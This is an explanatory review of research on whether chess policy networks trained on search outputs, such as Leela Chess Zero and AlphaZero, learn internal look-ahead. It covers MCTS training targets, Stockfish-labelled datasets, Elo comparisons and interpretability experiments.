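# Whether policy networks trained on search outputs learn to look ahead

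## Chess engines, policy networks and what look-ahead means

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, traditionally by search. It generates positions that could arise from the current one, evaluates them, and compares the moves that lead to them. DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, added a neural network that guides the search and is trained to predict the search's results. The trained network plays strong chess even without search. Researchers disagree about whether it does so by working out future moves internally or by some method that takes less computation.

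*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a puzzle. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6. (Letters name the board's columns, called files, and numbers name its rows.) The knight checks the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn in front of the king, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. A "move" here means one player's turn, so the rook reaches h4 on the 3rd move, although players call this a mate in two because they count only the winner's moves. The whole sequence, with both sides playing their best moves, is called the principal variation.

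After the second move White is a knight down, and only the coming rook move justifies the sacrifice. A human or a conventional engine can discover this by going through the moves. Leela's network receives the starting position, runs once from input to output (a forward pass), and gives every legal move a probability, with knight to g6 the highest.

The puzzle matters outside chess because training rewarded the network for giving the same answers as a search, by whatever means. A network that learns only from a planner's choices may learn to plan, or it may learn a very large stock of good responses, and on familiar positions the two would play alike. In the 2024 interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked Jenner whether this bears on the risks of AI. Jenner answered that people who work on those risks worry about models that plan internally, and that a general method for detecting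 such planning would be useful. He doubted that his own results do much to reduce the risk, partly because chess is an unusually clean domain. He and his co-authors chose chess partly for that reason, because people know how to build a chess planner by hand and so know what to look for inside a network.

### Search, networks and ratings

The classical method goes back to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which treated the game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move or reply is a branch to a new position. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives some 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

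So a program has to stop early and estimate. Shannon's example of an evaluation function, *f*, compares the two sides' material: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and 200 for the king so that checkmate outweighs everything else. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The program then assumes that both sides choose what is best for themselves. If White's move *i* and Black's reply *j* lead to position P(i, j), White should pick the *i* that attains

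max over *i* of ( min over *j* of *f*(P(i, j)) ).

This procedure is called minimax. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and expects +1. Deeper searches add more alternating maxima and minima. Shannon warned that *f* means little in the middle of an exchange. In the knight puzzle, for example, a search that stops after the pawn takes the knight finds White three points worse off, while a search one move deeper finds mate.

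AlphaZero and Leela use a more selective procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores some moves more deeply than others, guided by a network with two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a prior probability, and the value head predicts the game's outcome from each position the search reaches (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The search visits moves with a high prior or a good predicted outcome more often, and the engine plays the most visited move. The visit counts then serve as the policy head's training target.

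Such a network can play without a tree search in two ways. The policy method plays the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. The value method runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value, which amounts to looking one move ahead outside the network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 191-million-parameter Leela network had a rating of 2374 with the policy method and 2466 with the value method.

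These are Elo ratings, which predict scores from rating differences. Player A's expected share of the points against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means about 64%. Human ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the same pool of players. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a searchless network rated 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess and 2299 in a tournament among engines. A bot that uses only a Leela policy network has passed 2600 on Lichess, but that figure is not comparable with the 2374 above.

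### How Leela reads a board

Much of the research on Leela's inner workings concerns a version called T82. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of text, and Leela does the same with the 64 squares as its tokens. A square's vector initially encodes which piece, if any, is on the square, whose it is, and which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn chess separately for each colour.

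Fifteen layers then update these vectors. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all. If the weight from g6 to h4 is large, the head adds information from the vector on h4 to the vector on g6. A small feed-forward network then processes each square's vector separately.

Some attention heads follow patterns that a chess player would recognize. In a related network, Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found a head that always attends to the opponent's queen and another that attends to pieces that can move to the square in question. Distance on the board had little effect on the attention weights. Of the 360 heads in T82, Jenner and colleagues counted 22 whose weights follow the knight's move, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. In the newer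 design of Monroe and colleagues, each weight combines a score for content with a score for geometry. In their example, which has a white rook on c1, the content score is high for important pieces and the geometry score is high for squares a rook's move away. The sum makes the rook's square attend to a pinned black knight on c5.

The preferred move changes across the layers. Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy head to the intermediate vectors for another mate-in-two position, where the solution begins with a knight sacrifice. Queen moves ranked highest at the input, followed by greedy captures in the early layers, checks at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

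The policy head scores a move using only the final vectors on its source and target squares. It transforms each vector and multiplies the two together to get the score, then discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that in the later version BT4, the information critical to a move converges on those two squares through the layers. In the knight puzzle, anything the network has computed about the rook on h4 can raise the score of knight to g6 only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square by the final layer. The value head reads all 64 squares and returns probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

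This layout lets researchers overwrite the vector on one square in one layer, or set a single attention weight to zero, and then measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

### Five hypotheses about the knight sacrifice

The simplest possibility is that the network has **memorised a table** of positions and moves. Shannon considered a "dictionary" with the correct move for every position, but dismissed it as unfeasible because he estimated that there were roughly 10⁴³ positions. T82 has only 109 million parameters, about 10⁸. It may have stored common openings in a similar way, but it cannot have stored the middle game.

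**Heuristics about the present board** need far less network capacity. A network could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, and apply that rule without considering later moves. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits, which makes a large collection of such rules plausible. In the puzzle, a rule that favours checks near the king would make knight to g6 more likely, while a rule against losing material would make it less likely.

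A commenter, p.b., proposed the idea of **multi-move patterns** in reply to Jenner's 2024 post, which has the same title as the paper. On this account, the network first learns that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often right when the king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It then learns the exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. With enough such conditions, the network recognises a three-move combination from the current position without working through the moves. People do this too. In a fast game, p.b. would check the pattern's conditions and play the sacrifice instantly.

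**Look-ahead** means that the network represents the later moves themselves and uses them to choose the current move. Jenner's working definition in the interview is deliberately broad. It covers a network that starts from the attractive mate on h4 and favours whatever prepares it, as well as one that takes each candidate move and considers good follow-ups. Considering one line is enough to count as look-ahead, so a network that examined a promising line, found it bad, and fell back on a safe move by rule of thumb would be looking ahead without searching.

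To do **internal search**, a network must consider several lines, evaluate each, and choose between them within the forward pass. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers more than one line.

| Hypothesis | New positions | Interventions on the network | Value output |
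|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | Fails unless the position occurred in training | No special role for squares of future moves | Right for stored positions, arbitrary elsewhere |
| Heuristics about the present board | Works where good moves look good; cannot tell a sound sacrifice from an unsound one | Large effects on squares that matter now, little on an empty h4 | Follows material and king safety, so it stays low for a side that is behind but has a forced mate |
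| Multi-move patterns | Works for common motifs and their usual exceptions; fails when a known motif meets an unfamiliar defence | Large effect on h4, since the pattern includes the rook's safe arrival there | High where the pattern went with wins in training; may disagree with the chosen move |
| Look-ahead | Works for unfamiliar combinations of familiar moves, up to some depth | Large effects on h4 and on the route from h4 to g6, through machinery that many unrelated positions share | Jumps towards a certain win when the network finds the mate |
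| Internal search | Also works when the most tempting line fails and another succeeds | With two separate mates on the board, disabling one changes little and disabling both removes the win | Follows the best line found |

Look-ahead is hard to distinguish from the use of stored patterns. Both predict that damage to h4 will make the network play worse, so Jenner and colleagues' observation of this effect on squares of that kind cannot decide between them. According to p.b., no such experiment could, even in principle, because on both accounts the information is present, and they differ in how it got there. A gap in the training data would separate them. Suppose no training game showed a bishop blocking a rook's mate on the h-file. A network that runs through the moves would still reject the sacrifice when a bishop can reach h6, while a network that relies on stored patterns would play it.

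Jenner replied that these are regions of one continuous spectrum. A network could learn the bishop's block only for a rook on h4, for the whole h-file, for every rook mate, or for bishop mates as well. At the far end is plain tree search with hardly any chess knowledge. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to attention heads that seem to help process future moves across a wide range of positions. Those heads are a fair reason to doubt that each combination has its own circuit. They don't fully answer p.b., who accepts that a pattern-recogniser can contain general parts, such as one that computes whether a bishop can reach h6, but holds that it can still be unable to use them in a combination it has never met. Experiments can measure how far the skill extends to unseen combinations, whatever one calls the middle of the spectrum.

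The value output offers a second test, since the policy and value heads read the same final vectors. If the network plays knight to g6 because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win. p.b. proposed a strict version of this test, which removes one tactical motif from the examples that teach a network to predict checkmate, keeps it in the examples that teach it to choose moves, and checks whether the network still predicts the mate. Jenner expected that it would for a narrow motif, because the heads share so much computation. Success would therefore be weak evidence for look-ahead, and failure would be more informative.

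The hypotheses are also not mutually exclusive. Jenner guesses that Leela always runs some look-ahead, but that in many positions heuristics already settle the move, so removing the look-ahead would not change the move. If so, evidence of look-ahead in sharp tactical puzzles is compatible with a network that relies on heuristics for most of an ordinary game.

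## How search results become training targets

Game programs learned from their own searches long before neural chess engines. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program compared its score for a position with the score from a search starting there, and adjusted its evaluation to bring the two closer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes two later chess programs that also learned from search. KnightCap adjusted its evaluation of the position at the end of the principal variation, and Meep adjusted its evaluation of every position in the search tree. Both learned only to evaluate positions, so they still needed a search to choose a move.

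Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to choose the moves as well. In their method, called expert iteration, a slow but strong tree search (the "expert") analyses many positions, and a fast neural network (the "apprentice") learns to predict the results. The apprentice's predictions then guide the expert's next searches. They tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. DeepMind had independently developed the same method for Go, in AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero is a more general version that also plays chess and shogi.

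### How one search runs

AlphaZero begins each search with a tree that contains only the current position, the root. It then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move during training. For every move *a* from every position *s* in the tree, it keeps a prior probability P(s, a) from the policy head, a visit count N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) returned by simulations through that move.

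A simulation starts with selection. The program walks down the tree from the root, and at each position it takes the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*. This rule is known as PUCT. Its first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used 1.5 for a program that he trained on one eight-GPU machine in two and a half days. In MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the constant rises slowly with the number of visits,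 from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800.

When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program expands the tree by adding that position. It runs the network on the position once to get priors for the available moves and an estimate *v* of the outcome. If the game is over in that position, the program takes the exact result from the rules instead.

The last stage is backup. The program carries *v* back up the path to the root, switching its point of view at every move, since what is good for White is bad for Black. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its average becomes

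Q ← (N · Q + v) / (N + 1).

Stockfish and other classical engines take a minimax over the positions they examine. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax carries the largest error up to the root. However, a discovery takes time to change the average. In the knight puzzle, each simulation adds one position, so the search needs at least three simulations through knight to g6 to reach the mate. The first two return the network's estimates for the positions after the sacrifice and after the pawn's capture, and those estimates stay in the average.

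### From visit counts to a loss

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a probability distribution over moves:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ).

When the temperature τ is 1, π(a) is the move's share of the visits. A lower temperature concentrates the distribution on the most visited move. In self-play, AlphaZero draws its move at random from π, which gives variety. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the policy head gives a low probability. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

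The program stores the position together with π and plays on. When the game ends, it also adds the result *z* to each stored position, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the policy target is available as soon as the search stops, while the value target isn't available until the game ends. The value target therefore also reflects every later move by both sides, including mistakes.

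For each stored position the network outputs move probabilities *p* and a predicted result *v*, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the game's result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's, which is smallest when *p* equals π. The third, scaled by *k*, keeps the weights small. In chess, AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, drawn from 44 million games of self-play. Sandmann and colleagues report that Leela's T82 was trained on the same two targets, the game's result and the search's distribution.

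A simpler target would be the single move that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues compared this target with visit shares in Hex, using 100,000 positions analysed by a search of 10,000 simulations. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the one trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visit shares, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search divides its visits between them, so the loss penalises confusing them only slightly. The penalty is larger where the search clearly favoured one move, and the choice more often matters in those positions.

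Self-play then uses the new weights, so each search evaluates its positions with a network trained on earlier searches. A training target can therefore reflect consequences beyond the deepest position in the tree.

### A worked example

Suppose a player has three legal moves: a natural capture, a quiet move and a knight sacrifice. The policy head gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every simulation through a given move return the same value, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The capture returns 0.5, the quiet move 0.4 and the sacrifice 0.9. An untried move has a Q of 0, *c* is 2, and √N(s) counts as 1 in the first simulation.

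The opening scores are 1.2 for the capture, 0.6 for the quiet move and 0.2 for the sacrifice, so the search starts with the capture. After three visits, the capture's score has fallen to 1.02, so the search tries the quiet move, which now scores 1.04. The sacrifice's bonus grows with the total number of visits, but its score doesn't pass the capture's until the 20th simulation, when it is 0.87 against 0.85. The first visit to the sacrifice returns 0.9, and the next 14 simulations all go to it as well.

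| Move | Prior | Value | Visits after 16 simulations | Target minus prior | Visits after 40 simulations | Target minus prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.60 | 0.5 | 12 (75%) | +0.15 | 16 (40%) | −0.20 |
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 0.4 | 4 (25%) | −0.05 | 6 (15%) | −0.15 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0 (0%) | −0.10 | 18 (45%) | +0.35 |

Training on the cross-entropy loss changes the policy head's raw score for each move in proportion to π(a) − p(a), the target minus the prior. With the target from 40 simulations, it raises the score of the sacrifice and lowers the scores of the other two moves. The loss is 1.42 for the old policy and would fall to its minimum, 1.01, if the network matched the target exactly. The minimum is above zero because the target is spread over three moves.

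After 16 simulations the loss has the opposite effect. The search has not yet visited the sacrifice, so the target gives it zero probability, and training makes the best move on the board even less likely. Larger searches and the noise at the root make this rarer. Braun writes that, on a small budget, searches with few simulations mostly repeat the moves the network already gives high probability, while very deep ones produce too few training positions. His program raised the number of visits per move from 300 to 800 during training.

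The weights that score this sacrifice also score moves in millions of other positions, so an update from this position also changes the scores of moves in any position that the network processes in a similar way.

### The old policy's share in the target

Even after 40 simulations the capture keeps 40% of the visits, although its value is far below the sacrifice's. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explained why. They showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the distribution *y* that maximises

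Σ_a Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (|A| + N).

Here N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of legal moves, and KL(P, y) = Σ_a P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a)) measures how far *y* has moved from the prior P. On its own, the first term would put all the probability on the move with the highest value. The second term holds the distribution near the old policy, and it grows without limit if *y* drops a move to which the prior gave some weight. Optimization with a penalty of this sort is called regularized. The exact solution is

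y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A move gets a large share if its prior is high or if its value comes close to α.

In the example, 40 simulations give λ = 0.29 and α = 0.96, and the formula gives 38% for the capture, 16% for the quiet move and 46% for the sacrifice. The search gave 40%, 15% and 45%. λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. With 800 simulations it is 0.07, and the formula gives about 10%, 4% and 85%.

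If one treats visit counts as continuous, the move that PUCT selects at each step is the one whose extra visit would increase the regularized objective fastest. The search therefore moves towards the solution one visit at a time. If the values stayed fixed, each move's share of visits would end up within (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N) of the exact solution, which is 3.5 percentage points for 30 legal moves and 800 simulations. (The proof adds one visit to every move's count to avoid dividing by zero.) In a real search the values keep changing, and the visit counts lag behind them.

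Grill and colleagues tested whether this lag matters by training on the exact solution instead of the visit shares. They used a scaled-down MuZero on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, their full variant, which also used the exact solution to search and to act, scored much better than the original. Most of the gain came from the new training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference. Chess training, with 600 or 800 simulations and about 30 legal moves, is closer to the 50-simulation case, so visit shares are probably an adequate target there.

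The target therefore mixes the network's existing preferences with the results of the search. When the two agree, the network learns almost nothing from the position, so Braun's program trains more often on positions where the search changed the move probabilities a lot. The mixture is also better suited to guiding a search than to choosing moves without one, which Miłosz and colleagues try to correct with further training.

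### Labels from Stockfish

The other route needs no self-play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had Stockfish 16 label the roughly 530 million that remained. They used the resulting dataset, ChessBench, to train the searchless network that was rated 2895 against humans.

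Stockfish searched each position for 50 milliseconds to produce a state value, then searched each legal move for another 50 milliseconds to produce an action value. There are 15.3 billion action values, and computing them one after another would have taken 8,864 days. The move with the highest action value became the position's best-move label. In a position with about 30 legal moves, this label is based on about 1.5 seconds of search, compared with 50 milliseconds for the state value.

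Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores to winning chances with a formula from Lichess,

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · centipawns)),

so a lead of one pawn becomes 59%. They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained the network to predict the bin, treating evaluation as a choice among categories. The label *q* covers more than one bin. It is a narrow bell curve around Stockfish's value, so a prediction that misses by one bin costs less than one that misses by fifty.

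| Target | Network's input | Training records | Loss | How the network then picks a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Position and a move | 15.3 billion | −Σ_z q(z) · log P(z given position and move) | Scores every legal move and plays the best |
| State value | Position | 530 million | −Σ_z q(z) · log P(z given position) | Scores the position after every legal move and plays the one worst for the opponent |
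| Best move | Position | 528 million | −log P(Stockfish's move given position) | Plays the most probable move |

In the table, *z* runs over the 128 bins. The best-move network chooses a move in a single forward pass. The other two need one pass per legal move, but neither builds a search tree.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the targets using networks of 9 million parameters. When all three networks trained on the same million games, the action-value network finished 492 Elo above the best-move network in a tournament among them, and the state-value network finished 257 above it. But a million games yield about 30 times as many action values as positions. When each network trained on 40 million records instead, the action-value network led the best-move network by 252 Elo and the state-value network led it by 264. The advantage of action values over state values thus came from their number.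 The best-move network was behind in both comparisons, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its label holds less information because it records only which move came first. They expect that training on a distribution over all moves would close most of the gap. They did not test this, but the result in Hex is consistent with it.

More search per label did not clearly help. With time limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, the small network's puzzle accuracy was 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3%. A larger network might benefit more from better labels.

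Some features of the labels are accidents of how they were made. Ruoss and colleagues did not clear Stockfish's memory between the moves of a position, so the moves it evaluated first got slightly weaker estimates than later ones. Their handling of forced mates mattered more. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as 100%. In the knight puzzle, a slower forced mate would therefore have received the same label as knight to g6. In one game against a human, their small network had a mate in three available but played a move that led to a mate in five. Because the network evaluates each position afresh, it can also switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues eventually had Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were winning.

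### What the targets leave out

AlphaZero averages over a selective tree, and Stockfish computes a minimax over a much larger one. In both cases, the network receives only the numbers at the root of the tree. Anthony and colleagues note that the result of a search fits into a vector of well under one kilobyte. For the knight puzzle, a self-play example would hold the position, the share of visits for each legal move, and the result of the game. It would not include the pawn's capture or the rook's mate on h4, although the search examined both.

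The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so if look-ahead and a multi-move pattern give knight to g6 the same probability, they have the same loss. Training may still favour one of them indirectly, because some computations are easier to reach through gradual weight adjustments, fit better into 15 layers, or work in more positions.

Later positions in the combination also enter the training data, but as separate examples. If the self-play game continues with the pawn taking the knight, the program runs a new search from there, and most of its visits go to the rook move. The network would lower its loss on the first position if it could reuse what it has learned from the third, so training allows look-ahead but doesn't require it.

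During training, Braun's network has an additional output that predicts the search's distribution for the next position, which directly rewards information about the opponent's reply. Sandmann and colleagues describe no such output in T82. Other researchers have written search trees out as text and trained networks to predict the search steps themselves.

Monroe and colleagues trained new networks on a fixed set of Leela's self-play games, searched at 600 positions per move. In early experiments, the new networks reached virtually identical strength whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the search. This suggests that their strength depends on the quality of the search results, though networks of equal strength could still use different internal methods.

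Ruoss and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from ChessBench. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that the network has never seen, so memorisation cannot explain its play. They infer that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. They are right to rule out memorisation, but their conclusion about search does not follow, because heuristics and multi-move patterns also carry over to new positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues were more careful about MuZero's policy network, which played Atari games well without search. They suggested that it had learned to "internalise the benefits of search", which a network could do without searching internally.

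## How much of the search's playing strength the network keeps

The simplest way to measure how much playing strength a network keeps is to rate the same engine with and without its search. In 2017 DeepMind did this for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The full program reached a rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below its opponent can expect to win about one game in 200,000. The gaps in chess are far smaller. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so dividing a network's rating of 2300 by an engine's rating of 2850 does not show that the network kept 80% of the engine's strength.

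### The 2024 tournament

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games from a range of standard openings. They also gave each player 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found every move of the solution. Their Leela network was T82, which they took for a convolutional network because its design was not yet public.

| Player | Search at the time of play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
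|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head | Compares all legal moves | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela T82, policy head | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela T82, value head | Compares all legal moves | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela T82 | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | Compares all legal moves | 2299 | 95.4% |
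| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero's search adds 693 Elo points to the strength of its policy head, and Leela's adds 566. With those gaps, the policy heads alone would score about 2% and 4% against their full engines. The transformer finished 412 points behind its teacher, which corresponds to a score of about 9% against it.

The teacher is also weaker than Stockfish could be with the same total time, because it spends as long on hopeless moves as on good ones. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish roughly the same total, 1.5 seconds per position, without dividing it equally among the moves, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935.

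Comparisons between different engines are less reliable than comparisons within one. AlphaZero and Leela learned from self-play and received the history of the game. The transformer learned from Stockfish's labels and received little more than the current position.

The puzzle scores do not follow the ratings closely either. Leela's policy head and the transformer are level in the tournament, but the transformer solved almost 7 percentage points more of the puzzles. It also nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, though its tournament rating was 171 points lower. Solving a puzzle is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem, because the network chooses each move afresh from the current position. In the knight puzzle, it has to choose knight to g6 from the starting position, but by its second turn the pawn has taken the knight and the network only has to find a mate in one.

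### What the transformer's strength depended on

Larger networks played better, with diminishing returns. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters reached Elo ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. Going from the second network to the third doubled both the parameters and the number of layers but added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues write that it is unclear whether more scaling would close the gap to Stockfish.

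In smaller experiments, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, meaning they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 or a million games, the overfitting disappeared, and larger networks were generally more accurate.

The variety of training positions mattered as well as their number. ChessBench contains each position once, although common openings occur in thousands of games. When Ruoss and colleagues instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They suspect that the repeated positions made the training data less varied.

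The paper also compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters, so deeper networks had narrower layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A network that carries out a search step by step across its layers should do better with more layers, and the results mostly fit this up to 16 layers. They would also fit a network that needs several layers to recognise complicated patterns. The dip at 4 layers suggests that single training runs vary a good deal.

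The choice of training target affected puzzle scores more than agreement with Stockfish. The action-value network chose Stockfish's move in 63.0% of test positions and the best-move network in 56.7%, a difference of about 6 points. On puzzles they scored 83.3% and 65.7%, a difference of almost 18 points. A puzzle usually has only one move that works, while most positions have several moves that are about equally good, so disagreeing with Stockfish in them does little harm.

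### Stronger searchless networks

Between August 2022 and February 2024, Leela's developers raised the strength of the policy head mainly by redesigning the network. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* compares four transformers with T78, the project's strongest convolutional network, which has 195 million parameters. In searchless play, BT1 (92 million parameters) gained 13 points over T78. BT2 gained 123 points with only 82 million parameters. It had more attention heads and a new module that adapts attention to the layout of the position. BT3 gained 179 points, and BT4, with 191 million parameters, gained 270.

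Monroe and colleagues rated the Leela network BT4 at 2374 with the policy method and 2466 with the value method. They fixed their scale by giving the 270-million-parameter transformer its old rating of 2299, so the figures are roughly comparable with those from the 2024 tournament. On that scale, BT4 plays better in one forward pass than the transformer does after scoring every legal move, and it uses about a fifty-sixth of the computation. With the value method, BT4 is about level with AlphaZero at 400 simulations, which was rated 2470. It solved 93.5% of the puzzles with the policy method and 97.2% with the value method.

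Its successor, BT5, has 240 million parameters. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen describe its play without search as near-superhuman in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). They connected a language model to BT5's internal vectors and trained it to explain its moves. The combined system reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, lower than BT5's own.

The engine with search has improved too, so a better policy head does not mean search is dispensable. Monroe and colleagues tested the full Leela engine with BT4 and with an older convolutional network of about the same size, and the engine was more than 100 points stronger with BT4. The two policy heads alone are 278 points apart, so search probably makes up for some of the weaker network's mistakes, although frequent draws between strong engines also compress rating differences. With networks of the new design, Leela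 beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout event and won two larger tournaments.

Long combinations remain difficult for BT4's policy head. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on forced mates and accepted any move that preserved the forced mate. The policy head solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five.

Some of this decline occurs because a longer mate offers more chances to go wrong, but a rough calculation suggests that the first move also gets harder to find. After the first move of a mate in five and the reply, a mate in four remains. If that position is about as hard as other mates in four, BT4 finds the first move in about 75% of mates in five (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three. Look-ahead limited to a few moves would have this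 effect, but so would reliance on learned patterns, because any particular long combination occurs less often in training than a short one.

Miłosz and colleagues also showed that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at playing games. After they trained BT4 further on puzzle solutions alone, its accuracy on 100,000 unseen puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original network. They attribute the drop in rating to training on positions unlike those that arise in the network's own games. Further training by self-play, in contrast, preserved its strength and added at most about 17 points.

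### Exchanging search for training

A designer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train a better network or to search longer at every move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this choice by training AlphaZero to play Hex. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Elo increased in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope on every board size, so each tenfold increase in training compute added about the same number of points. Jones also found that training and search could substitute for each other according to a simple relationship.

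This surprised Jones, who had thought computation during play was worth much less than computation during training. Jones's eventual explanation is that a search needs a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for the whole range of positions that might occur. A searchless network therefore has to be trained for positions that it will mostly never meet.

The result supports the idea that a network can learn some of what a search would otherwise provide. It does not show how the network stores what it learns, and Jones warned that the smooth curves might be specific to Hex, which has simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* mentions similar curves for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

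### Whether comparing all legal moves is already a search

The value method evaluates the position after each legal move, so the word "searchless" can be disputed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reasonably describes the method as emulating "a search of depth 1".

The 270-million-parameter transformer is a borderline case. It scores a move without seeing the resulting position, so it has to compute the move's effect itself, but a program outside the network still compares the scores. Ruoss and colleagues claim only that their network uses no *explicit* search, and indeed nothing outside the network examines the opponent's replies.

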